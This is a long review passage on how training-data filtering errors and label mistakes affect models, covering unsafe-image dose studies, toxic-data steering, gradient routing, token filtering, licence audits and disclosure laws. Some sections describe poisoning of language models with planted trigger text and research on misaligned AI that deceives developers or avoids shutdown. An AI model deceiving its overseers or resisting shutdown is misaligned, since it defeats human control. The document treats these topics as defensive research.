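For most pairs, the figures Kumar and colleagues report don't support their description of the safety labels as "effectively inverted". They report that 17.8% of chosen answers were safe and that 16.0% of pairs had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, so both answers were safe in about 1.8% of pairs. Only 2.1% of rejected answers were safe, so annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one in at most about 0.3% of pairs. In about 82% of pairs, both answers were unsafe. The label may still correctly identify the less harmful answer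 in those pairs, and would mislead only a developer who treated that answer as safe.

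## How much harm do missed documents do, and can training compensate?

A filter with 98% recall leaves 2% of the unwanted documents in the corpus, but experiments suggest that the resulting model can have more than 2% of the unwanted knowledge or behaviour. The first missed documents tend to do more damage than later ones, and a model can produce unwanted output even when the filter misses nothing.

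### Image models with measured amounts of unsafe data

The clearest measurements come from image models. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. The original collection had 7.94 million captioned images, all made by other image models. The classifier LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of these (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers removed the flagged images to get a share of 0% and duplicated them to get higher shares. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, including 9,000 meant to elicit unsafe images, and used LlavaGuard to classify the results.

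| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images | Rise per added point of unsafe training images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 3.3 points |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.3 points |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.2 points |

Cutting the unsafe share of the data from 9.6% to 5% lowers the rate of unsafe output by less than one percentage point, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowers the rate by four points. A developer with a poor filter may therefore gain little from improving it somewhat, because most of the benefit comes from removing nearly all the unsafe data.

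The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of one million, raising their share to 9.6%, the model's unsafe rate was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% for the full collection. When they kept the share at 1.2%, collections of one million and 7.94 million images gave similar rates. A model also trains on unsafe images more often when their share is higher, so the researchers trained another model, with a share of 0.6%, for twice as long. Its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

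Some kinds of image did more harm than others. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images in the original collection but accounted for only about a fifth of the four-point increase, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for more than two fifths. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe whatever share of the training images was unsafe, so a developer who tested only ordinary use wouldn't notice that a filter had failed.

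LlavaGuard both selected the training images and classified the output, which could have exaggerated the link between them. Three other classifiers showed the same pattern, but the four classifiers' estimates for the 0% model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%.

### Unsafe output without unsafe training images

The model trained on the original collection, with its 96,000 unsafe images, produced unsafe pictures 20.6% of the time. The model trained without those images still did so 16.6% of the time, so an unsafe output is poor evidence that a filter missed something.

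The 0% collection may not have been fully clean, since 1.0% of its images were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers. Friedrich and colleagues argue that this is far too little to explain a floor of 16.6%, but in their own results a share of 1.2% was enough to raise the rate by four points. A stricter test supports their argument better. They removed every image that any of the four classifiers flagged, another 14.7% of the collection, and trained a new model, which still had an unsafe rate of 13.6%.

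The drop from 16.6% to 13.6% may be partly chance. When the team trained the 0% model five times with different random starting points, its average rate varied from 14.5% to 19.3%. The floor also appears when the training images are real photographs instead of computer-generated ones. A model trained on 1.5 million real photographs that LlavaGuard had judged safe had a rate of 23.1%.

The most likely explanation is that the model combines harmless things it has learned, such as a person, a knife and a red liquid, into a scene that no training image contained. The floor also depends partly on the text encoder, a separate component that turns the prompt into numbers for the image generator. Replacing it with one trained to suppress unsafe concepts lowered the floor to 9.6%.

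Later training can also undo some of the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 3,350 attractive images that all four classifiers had labeled safe, and every model's unsafe rate rose. The 0% model went from 16.6% to 25.3%, about where the 5% model had been before fine-tuning, and the 9.6% model went from 26.4% to 32.2%. Filtering still helped, but the gap shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models' pictures more realistic and therefore more likely to be classified as unsafe.

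A language model could have a similar floor for behaviour such as rudeness, but probably a lower one for specific technical facts, which would fit the results of *Deep Ignorance*.

### The failure of LAION-5B's safety tags

Some missed documents do harm beyond their effect on what the model learns. LAION-5B, a public dataset released in 2022, lists more than five billion links to captioned images. The German non-profit LAION automatically scored each image for how likely it was to be unsafe, and used automatic filters meant to remove illegal images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained more than 3,000 entries suspected of showing child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

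LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists supplied by child-protection organisations.

The suspected entries made up roughly one in two million, too few for a random sample to reveal. A share that small may hardly change a model's average output, but possessing even one such image is a crime in many countries. Matching images against a list is much more precise than using a general safety score, but it finds only images already identified. Withdrawing the dataset couldn't change models already trained on it.

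### Diffuse knowledge and planted text

The share mattered in the image experiments, and it probably also matters for diffuse knowledge, which is spread over many documents that each contribute a little. If a filter has removed thousands of papers on a family of viruses, the few it missed may add little.

Planted text is different because an attacker writes it to teach the model one particular response, often to a cue that appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the other documents do little to counteract it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a small and nearly constant number of planted documents can affect models of different sizes, so a developer can't rely on a larger corpus to dilute them.

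Better recall may not solve the problem. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that text can pass a safety screen and still do harm when a developer trains a model on it. Developers measure recall against their own definition of harmful text, so they might not count such a document as a miss.

### When some toxic text helps

Missed documents can also have a benefit. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter language models on a fixed amount of fairly clean web text, adding enough text from 4chan to make up between 0% and 25% of the data. More 4chan text generally made the models' output more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to correct.

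The researchers tried several corrections. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful text. Another was preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers. The most effective was steering, which finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activity away from it as the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores on a scale of 0 to 100 for prompts from the ToxiGen test.

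| Correction | No added toxic text | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The results for weak steering are the fairest comparison, because the two models predicted ordinary text about equally well after it. Strong steering gave the model trained on toxic text its score of 2.6, but it also damaged that model's ability to predict ordinary text much more than the other model's.

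Li and colleagues propose that a model with few examples of toxic text represents toxicity together with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also suppresses those concepts. With more examples, the model represents toxicity more separately. In support of this, simple classifiers that used the model's internal activity identified toxic text more accurately after training with 25% toxic text than after training with none. The benefit for steering peaked at a toxic share of about 10%.

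This is a good argument against assuming that every miss is harmful, but it doesn't justify a careless filter. The researchers added large, known amounts of toxic text, whereas a filter's misses may be far too few to help. The corrections also leave the knowledge in the model. That hardly matters for insults, which most people can write without help, but it does matter for instructions on making a toxin. The toxic text also didn't protect the model when no correction was applied. An automated search for prompts that elicit harmful answers succeeded 82% of the time against the model trained on 10% toxic text and 80% of the time against the other model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 38.5% and 46%.

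### Text about how AI behaves

Text can also influence a model by describing how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories, news and research about misaligned AI make a model more likely to act misaligned itself. A misaligned system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users want, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

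The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used lists of terms to remove most text about AI, along with negative text about other intelligent non-human characters. For two others, they kept the original corpus and added artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. One set described AI systems that chose a harmful action, and the other described systems that chose the right action in similar situations.

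They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it questions with two possible actions. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect would generalise.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 45% | 40% |
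| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing AI text clearly helped. The filter removed 9.3% of the main training documents, including much neutral discussion, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from removing negative portrayals. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by six points on the questions they covered and had no effect on the others. As with the unsafe images, adding more bad material to a corpus that already contained some had less effect than one might expect.

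Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, possibly because many of the added documents describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, while the filtered model was trained on almost no such examples. A filter that relied on words like "deceive" and "shutdown" could easily remove the most useful documents along with the harmful ones.

The difference persisted after the same conversational and safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the original corpus. The model trained on additional bad examples also did better than the original-corpus model, which resembles Li and colleagues' finding.

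A developer can make this correction late. When the team added the good examples only in an extra stage equal to about 1% of base training, the misalignment rate after the later safety training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. The correction also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

These results are promising for developers who can't find every harmful description of AI, but they come from one training run per condition. The models also only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Tice and colleagues found that the good examples didn't prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned when it was later trained on a narrow set of harmful data, so the method is unlikely to make up for every kind of missed document.

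### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Good examples can change what a model does with dangerous knowledge, but they don't remove that knowledge. With ordinary filtering, the model still trains on any dangerous document the filter misses. Another approach uses the documents the filter does find to influence where the model stores knowledge of the whole subject, so that the developer can later delete that part of the model.

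Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, by calculating a gradient for each one, which indicates the change that would improve the current prediction. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these changes, depending on the document's label. In simplified form,

change to a parameter = −learning rate × mask × gradient,

where the learning rate sets the size of each step. The mask is 1 if the document may change that parameter and 0 if it may not. For text flagged as dangerous, the developer sets the mask to 1 only in a reserved part of the model. After training, the developer deletes that part and briefly trains the rest on harmless text to repair any damage.

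This can work even on documents that the filter missed, through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved part has learned a subject from flagged documents, it also helps to predict unflagged documents on the same subject, which leaves less error for the other parameters to learn from. In one test, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single reserved position in a 303-million-parameter model, and that position also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

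They tested incomplete labels on a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of simple children's stories. They aimed to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees, which made up 20% of the collection. They labelled different proportions of these stories and treated the rest as ordinary text. When the labels were complete, filtering did best at preventing the model from quickly relearning the subject. Whenever labels were incomplete, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after further training on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and this effect grew as more text was routed.

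A related method, which gives each kind of story its own module, failed when the labels were incomplete. The unlabelled forest stories trained the module for ordinary stories, so deleting the forest module didn't remove the knowledge. Gradient routing avoids this because the reserved part stays active when the model processes unlabelled text.

Shilov and colleagues write that gradient routing is robust even when developers find only half of the harmful samples. Cloud and colleagues' results give this claim limited support. Their method beat filtering at every level of incomplete labelling, but filtering is a weak baseline when half of the target stories remain in the training data, and beating it doesn't mean that the method works as well with half the labels as with all of them. The evidence also comes from a very small model with labels missing at random. If a filter always missed one kind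 of document, such as forum posts in plain language, absorption might work less well because the flagged text would resemble the missed text less.

Cloud and colleagues also tried the method on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the reserved part of the model initially damaged its predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of virology papers. They then repaired the model by training it on ordinary text, and briefly retrained it on two virology papers. After this, its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.182 higher than before on virology and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. This suggests that the model lost some knowledge specific to virology, but the test didn't compare the method with filtering.

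### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, a version of gradient routing. The original method blocks gradients partway through the calculation, which also alters the gradients of other parameters. Selective gradient masking first calculates every gradient normally, then sets the unwanted ones to zero.

Each document goes into one of three groups. Text that the classifier confidently flags as dangerous can change only the reserved parameters. For text it confidently labels harmless, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the model learns to work without them. Uncertain text goes through ordinary training, so developers don't have to label every ambiguous document as dangerous or harmless.

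The main test of label errors used a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The researchers deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. They then compared the model's remaining Spanish with that of ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish, and calculated

leakage = equivalent amount of Spanish text / amount of unlabelled Spanish text.

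When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, compared with 100% by definition for ordinary filtering. It also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

These figures may understate the leakage, because after the deletion a model can give Spanish words extremely low probabilities even if it still knows some Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main comparisons but not in their leakage measurements. In the corrected comparison, selective masking still prevented more Spanish learning than filtering at every nonzero rate of missing labels, but it made the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English performance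 matched what the filtered model had reached about 80% of the way through training.

A second test used natural labelling errors. The researchers tried to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. Articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, but articles on medicine and chemistry also contain biology. When the researchers filtered out only the biology articles, the model kept much of its biology knowledge. When they filtered out the related articles too, it lost much of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry. Selective masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more of the related knowledge than the stricter filter.

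The loss of general ability was equivalent to wasting about 5% or 6% of the training compute (the paper gives both figures). The knowledge was about as hard to restore as it was after filtering. Fine-tuning on text that was half biology brought the original ability back after 350 steps, compared with 350 for the stricter filter and 325 for the narrower one. When an established method was used to remove the knowledge after training, restoring it took only 50 steps.

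The model also trains on the dangerous text before the developer deletes the reserved part of the model. Shilov and colleagues consider this useful because one training run produces both a public model and a more knowledgeable version for trusted researchers. The developer must then keep the knowledgeable version secure, a problem that doesn't arise if a filter removes the text before training.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

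*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a different way to reduce the harm from imperfect labels. A classifier labels each token using the words on both sides of it, and the developer filters only the flagged tokens. The researchers tested two versions, and in both the model doesn't learn to predict the flagged tokens. The first version leaves them visible as context. The second replaces them with a marker, which hides the content completely but interrupts the surrounding text.

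The team used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's predictions of medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training compute, and the document-filtered model's with about 1/30. The two filtered models probably differ less in practical ability than in these ratios, since both kinds of filtering reduced scores on two medical exams to about the level of guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects. Running the 224-million-parameter classifier took a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

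Token labels are harder to get right than document labels. The token classifier had an F1 of 89.4% on educational web pages, compared with 94.1% for a similar classifier of whole documents. To see how much errors matter, the researchers randomly reversed some of the token labels. If the classifier is right with probability a and a fraction r of its labels are reversed, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

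The original classifier was right about 89% of the time, so reversing 10% of its labels raises the error rate from about 11% to about 19%. In models with up to 521 million parameters, small increases in error made filtering much less effective, while further increases did less damage. The image experiments showed the same general pattern. But reversing labels creates both misses and false alarms, so the test doesn't show the effect of misses alone.

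A developer with an inaccurate classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing a token, but this also removes more harmless text. The researchers found that larger models could learn general subjects well from the remaining text, although stricter filtering always had some downside. This remedy requires harmless text to spare, which a developer may not have for a small language or a specialised subject.

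Token filtering also left the models easier to control than Li and colleagues' results might suggest. After the models were trained to refuse medical questions, the 1.8-billion-parameter model pretrained with markers in place of medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused many ordinary requests too. The researchers think a model can easily distinguish a subject that barely appeared in its training data from a familiar one, whereas recognising toxicity depends on how people use familiar words. Their filtered models were much worse at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer would probably have more trouble getting one to answer questions about neurology but refuse those about infectious diseases.

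## Can documentation and audits catch these errors?

Developers can limit the damage from a wrong label during training, but it is better to find the error beforehand. Dataset creators can help by documenting what they collected and how, and outsiders by comparing the labels with the data. In practice, the documentation is often missing, and auditors who checked licence labels found many mistakes.

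### What a datasheet records

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document for datasets similar to the datasheet that comes with an electronic component, which lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The proposed questions cover why a dataset was created, what it contains, how the data was collected, cleaned and labelled, and how the dataset is used, distributed and maintained. Dataset cards, which serve as the front pages of datasets on Hugging Face, cover many of the same topics.

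Several of the questions bear directly on labelling errors. They cover whether the dataset contains errors or noise, and whether and how the creators verified anything they inferred, such as a program's guess at a language. Another is about whether the creators collected the data in the period when people wrote it, and it gives a recent crawl of old news articles as an example of a mismatch. Developers who read an honest answer would know not to treat crawl dates as dates of writing.

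A datasheet can include only what its creators know. If they don't realise that a supplier enters 1899 for every undated book, they can't mention it. Gebru and colleagues accept this limit and write that they don't intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains. They also advise against automating the writing of datasheets, because they want the questions to make creators think about their choices.

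### How complete the records are

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first published in 2023) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four platforms. Of these pages, 95% described earlier uses of the dataset, but only 39% described how the creators had sampled, cleaned or labelled it, and 19% gave the time of collection. None listed corrections to earlier mistakes.

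Every page on OpenML and the UCI repository gave a licence, compared with 48% of pages on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute such gaps to whether the platform provides a field for the information.

Later studies cover far more datasets but check fewer fields. For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) collected the metadata of 554,300 Hugging Face datasets in December 2025. Only 10.2% listed a language and 12.9% a task. Poelman, Chen and de Lhoneux (2026) report in *QQ* that by June 2026 the platform had 1,051,735 datasets, of which 119,583 (11.4%) had a language tag.

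These shares make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Some datasets hold images or measurements and have no language to declare. People also download documented datasets much more often. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that only 31% of datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 had a card with any content, but those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. But in the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, only 2.1% of the text was about social impact, biases and limitations, which is where a reader would look for known faults.

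A completed field may also be wrong. Poelman and colleagues found 26 country codes that uploaders had used as language codes, such as "gr" and "jp", and 34 obsolete codes. They checked only the codes, so they would have missed a valid code on text in another language.

The region field is almost useless for tracing where data came from. Wilson and colleagues found it filled in for 99.8% of datasets, and all but 316 of those entries were the United States. They reasonably interpret the field as the location of the servers. *AtlasNLP* (2026), which maps the countries that language datasets represent, concludes that the platform's region field probably reflects account defaults rather than the data's origin. A developer who used it to balance text from different countries would repeat the 1899 mistake.

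Research papers are more informative than download pages. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) looked for the 30 fields of Croissant, a standard format for machine-readable documentation, in 602 papers that introduce datasets. The papers documented 64% of the fields on average. Nearly all named the creators, but fewer than a quarter said when the data was collected. The average is approximate because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracted the information, and people checked its work on only 102 of the papers.

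The same study suggests that a model can now draft much of a datasheet. Human checkers judged the model's entry fully correct in 83.4% of their ratings. But they compared the entry with the paper, not the dataset, so if the paper gave the wrong collection dates, an accurate extraction would copy them. Better extraction also can't fix a field that people understand in different ways. The checkers agreed slightly less than they would have by chance on the publisher field, because some took it to mean the website that hosts the data and others the conference or the authors' institution.

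### Licences as a test of self-reported labels

Licences are a good test of self-reported labels, because an auditor can often find out what the creators originally stated. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Mahari, Chen and colleagues checked the licences of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. The error rates they found don't necessarily apply to pretraining corpora.

Annotators gathered every licence they could find for each dataset, then looked for one that the creators had given to the data itself. They sorted the datasets into four groups: commercial use allowed, non-commercial use only, academic use only, and no licence specified. They then compared their results with the labels on three platforms. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts, using each platform's labels as a filter for data that allows commercial use.

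| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence specified | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Label too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Precision for commercial use | 67% | 38% | 89% |
| Recall for commercial use | 41% | 21% | 37% |

The annotators found no licence for 31% of the datasets, so more than half of the licences missing from the platform were recorded elsewhere.

The published counts show that the "too permissive" row includes restricted datasets for which the platform gave no licence. Hugging Face explicitly labelled 122 restricted datasets as open to commercial use, which is 6.6% of all the datasets and 28% of the restricted ones.

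A company that relied on Hugging Face's labels in 2023 would have found 176 of the 856 datasets that allowed commercial use, along with 286 others, so only 38% of its selections would have been correct. For 164 of the 286, the annotators could find no licence from the creators. Mahari and colleagues argue that developers can often use such data commercially, depending on the country and how much legal risk they accept. Counting these datasets as correct would raise the share to 74%. The annotators also treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, although it is disputed whether those terms restrict people who didn't generate the data themselves.

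A GitHub repository often contains both a dataset and the code that produced it. Many of the errors seem to have occurred because contributors assumed that the code's licence also covered the data.

### How restrictions disappear

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone reuse a work, provided they keep the licence text and any copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues searched for both in 1,015 Hugging Face datasets with permissive labels (*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, February 2026). They found the full licence text in 36 datasets, a copyright notice in 30, and both in 23, or 2.3%. Among permissively licensed applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both. The search covered only files with likely names, but in a test it found 93.6% of what a full scan found, so missed files can't explain such a large gap.

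The labels outside the 2.3% may still be accurate. Someone who chooses "MIT" from a menu probably wants to permit reuse, and the researchers didn't compare the labels with the creators' intentions. But without a notice that names the rights holder, a later user can't easily check who gave permission. Even complete notices tend to get lost. In 58 cases where developers had trained a model on a fully documented dataset, only 16 of the models included the dataset's notice.

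A second audit from the same group, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed licences through 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. In chains where all three had a declared licence, a permissive licence on the dataset matched the application's licence 95.1% of the time. For every type of licence with stronger conditions, the rate was below 7%. For example, one Wikipedia dataset requires people who adapt it to share the result under similar terms, but its conditions last through to the application in 86 of the 4,849 chains that start with it.

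The contrast between 95.1% and 7% is probably less meaningful than it looks. If developers put a permissive licence on everything they release, without checking what it was built from, permissive licences will seem to be passed on and all others will seem to be dropped. The law is also unsettled on whether a model must carry the licence of its training data, so a lost condition isn't always a violation. But a user who checks only the final label won't learn about the restriction.

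Missing licences are also common, and 62.3% of all the chains have at least one. Popular datasets strongly affect this figure because each one starts many chains. The most common 10% of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of cases where a model with a declared licence was trained on a dataset without one. They include the Pile and BookCorpus, which developers have used for pretraining. Correcting a small number of records would therefore repair a large share of the chains.

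Both audits leave out most models, because only 7.1% of those on Hugging Face have any declared training data. These models may have better or worse licence records than the rest.

### What a wrong licence changes

A licence normally affects a model by determining which documents enter the training data. *Common Corpus* and *The German Commons* describe datasets meant to contain openly licensed text, so a false open licence could admit a document that should be excluded, and a missing one could exclude a document that belonged. A single label can also cover a large amount of text. Books3 held 196,640 books from a pirate library and, according to Jewitt, Li and colleagues, circulated under an MIT licence. A developer who filtered by that label would have accepted every book.

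Licence errors can also change the mixture, because different licences tend to cover different kinds of text. In the audit by Mahari and colleagues, 45.5% of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use were synthetic, compared with 12.8% of those open to commercial use. If a platform wrongly labels restricted datasets as open, a developer who relies on its labels will probably get more machine-written text than expected.

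None of these three audits involved training a model, so they provide evidence about records, not model behaviour. A licence also doesn't indicate whether a text is accurate or well written. A model trained on Books3 would learn the same things from it regardless of its licence label.

The legal consequences can still be serious. According to the second Jewitt audit, a US court held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and the company settled for $1.5 billion.

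### Deleting doubtful text or marking it

A corpus builder who doubts a label can delete the document or keep it with a note. When building the pre-1840 Chinese corpus, Liu left out 825 books that the language model couldn't date, along with 245 modern critical editions. Deleting doubtful books is reasonable for a corpus with a strict cutoff, where including a late book does more harm than missing an early one. However, obscure works are probably harder to date than famous ones, so the deletions may have removed some kinds of writing more than others.

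In August 2026, Harvard's library team released *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026), a new version of its scanned books. The team wanted to avoid the usual methods for cleaning web text, which often keep only English and drop near-duplicates. Keeping only English would have discarded half the collection.

The new version adds marks to the text so that a short program can select or remove passages. The marks separate the main text from front and back matter, such as title pages, forewords and indexes. They also give each paragraph's language, link the paragraph to any duplicates elsewhere in the collection, and record how well a small language model predicted it.

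Paragraph-level labels can correct errors that a label for the whole book can't. If a catalogue lists a volume as Latin but most of it is a French translation, a developer can separate the French paragraphs from the Latin ones and use them for different purposes. A developer who dates a 1920 edition of a Jane Austen novel to 1813 can also leave out the front matter, where a modern introduction would usually appear. But the process doesn't check the catalogue's dates, so it won't correct a misdated journal.

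The marks also contain errors. The classifier that finds front and back matter is 97% accurate, and the one that identifies its type, such as an index or a foreword, is 90% accurate. The team trained both on synthetic examples and seems to have tested them on held-out examples of the same kind, so accuracy on real scans could be lower.

The team also deleted some material instead of marking it, including near-duplicate pages within a volume, page numbers, and running headers and footers. Anyone who needs these can go back to the original release. The main advantage of marking is that a mistaken mark has no effect until a developer acts on it, and the next developer can still ignore it.

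Marking passages works well when their date, language or quality is in doubt. It works less well for dangerous material, because anyone who downloads the corpus also gets the marked passages, and the marks would make them easier to find.

### Why a clean result can mean very little

Corpus builders often search a cleaned corpus again to confirm that the errors are gone. Suppose a corpus that should stop at 1840 contains 1,000 later books, and the builder deletes every book that names a later emperor. A second search for the same names will find nothing, whether the deletion removed 900 of the later books or only 90. Liu ran such a search and reported that the counts for most of the listed names had dropped to zero, but pointed out that this "only confirms that the rules ran".

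A better check uses markers that played no part in the cleaning, such as the names of modern publishers. If 200 books contained one of these before the cleaning and 60 still do, the rules removed 70% of them:

estimated recall = 1 − (books with new markers after cleaning / books with new markers before).

If the rules worked equally well on the other late books, about 300 of the original 1,000 remain. The true number is probably higher, because a book that mentions a modern publisher is also more likely to mention a later emperor. The rules will therefore tend to work better on the books used for the estimate than on late books with few obvious clues.

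One problem Liu found when searching for new markers was a gap in the rules. The list of forbidden reign names began with the reign that started in 1851, so prefaces from the 1840s had passed. Liu found 14 such dates in 11 books, which repeating the first search could not have revealed.

Reading a random sample avoids having to choose markers, but it works only for common errors. If a reader checks n random documents and finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. After 1,000 documents with no errors, that upper limit is 0.3%. In the 38.8 billion English pages left after *Olmo 3*'s first filters, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 116 million pages with errors.

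A sample also stops being a fair test once the builder has used it to improve the rules. Liu read 150 of the books the model had dated before 1840, found one probable error and one doubtful case, and added a rule that catches both. As Liu notes, the sample therefore can't be used to estimate how many errors remain. Even the audit of FineWeb2's Slovak text, in which a native speaker judged the samples blind, left the number of missed errors unknown.

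### What the disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), whose first section covers the provider, the model, the types of data and their overall size. The Commission describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". According to the Spanish government's open-data site, datos.gob.es (2025), the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, so an older model may still lawfully have no summary in late 2026.

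California's law, AB 2013, has required similar documentation since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems, including free ones, that are offered to Californians and were released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the summary must include the sources and owners of the data, its licensing status, the types of labels, any cleaning and its purpose, the use of synthetic data, and the period of collection.

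Under either law, a label error rate would become public only if a developer chose to publish it. A company can state what types of labels it used without checking any of them. If it copied its licence information from a hosting platform, its public statement will repeat the platform's mistakes.

The disclosures could still help outsiders find some errors. If a company names a dataset and its licence, anyone can check that licence against what the dataset's creators originally stated, as Mahari and colleagues did. Dates are harder to check. California asks developers when they collected the data, but not whether people wrote it in the same period, a question that Gebru and colleagues include in their datasheet.
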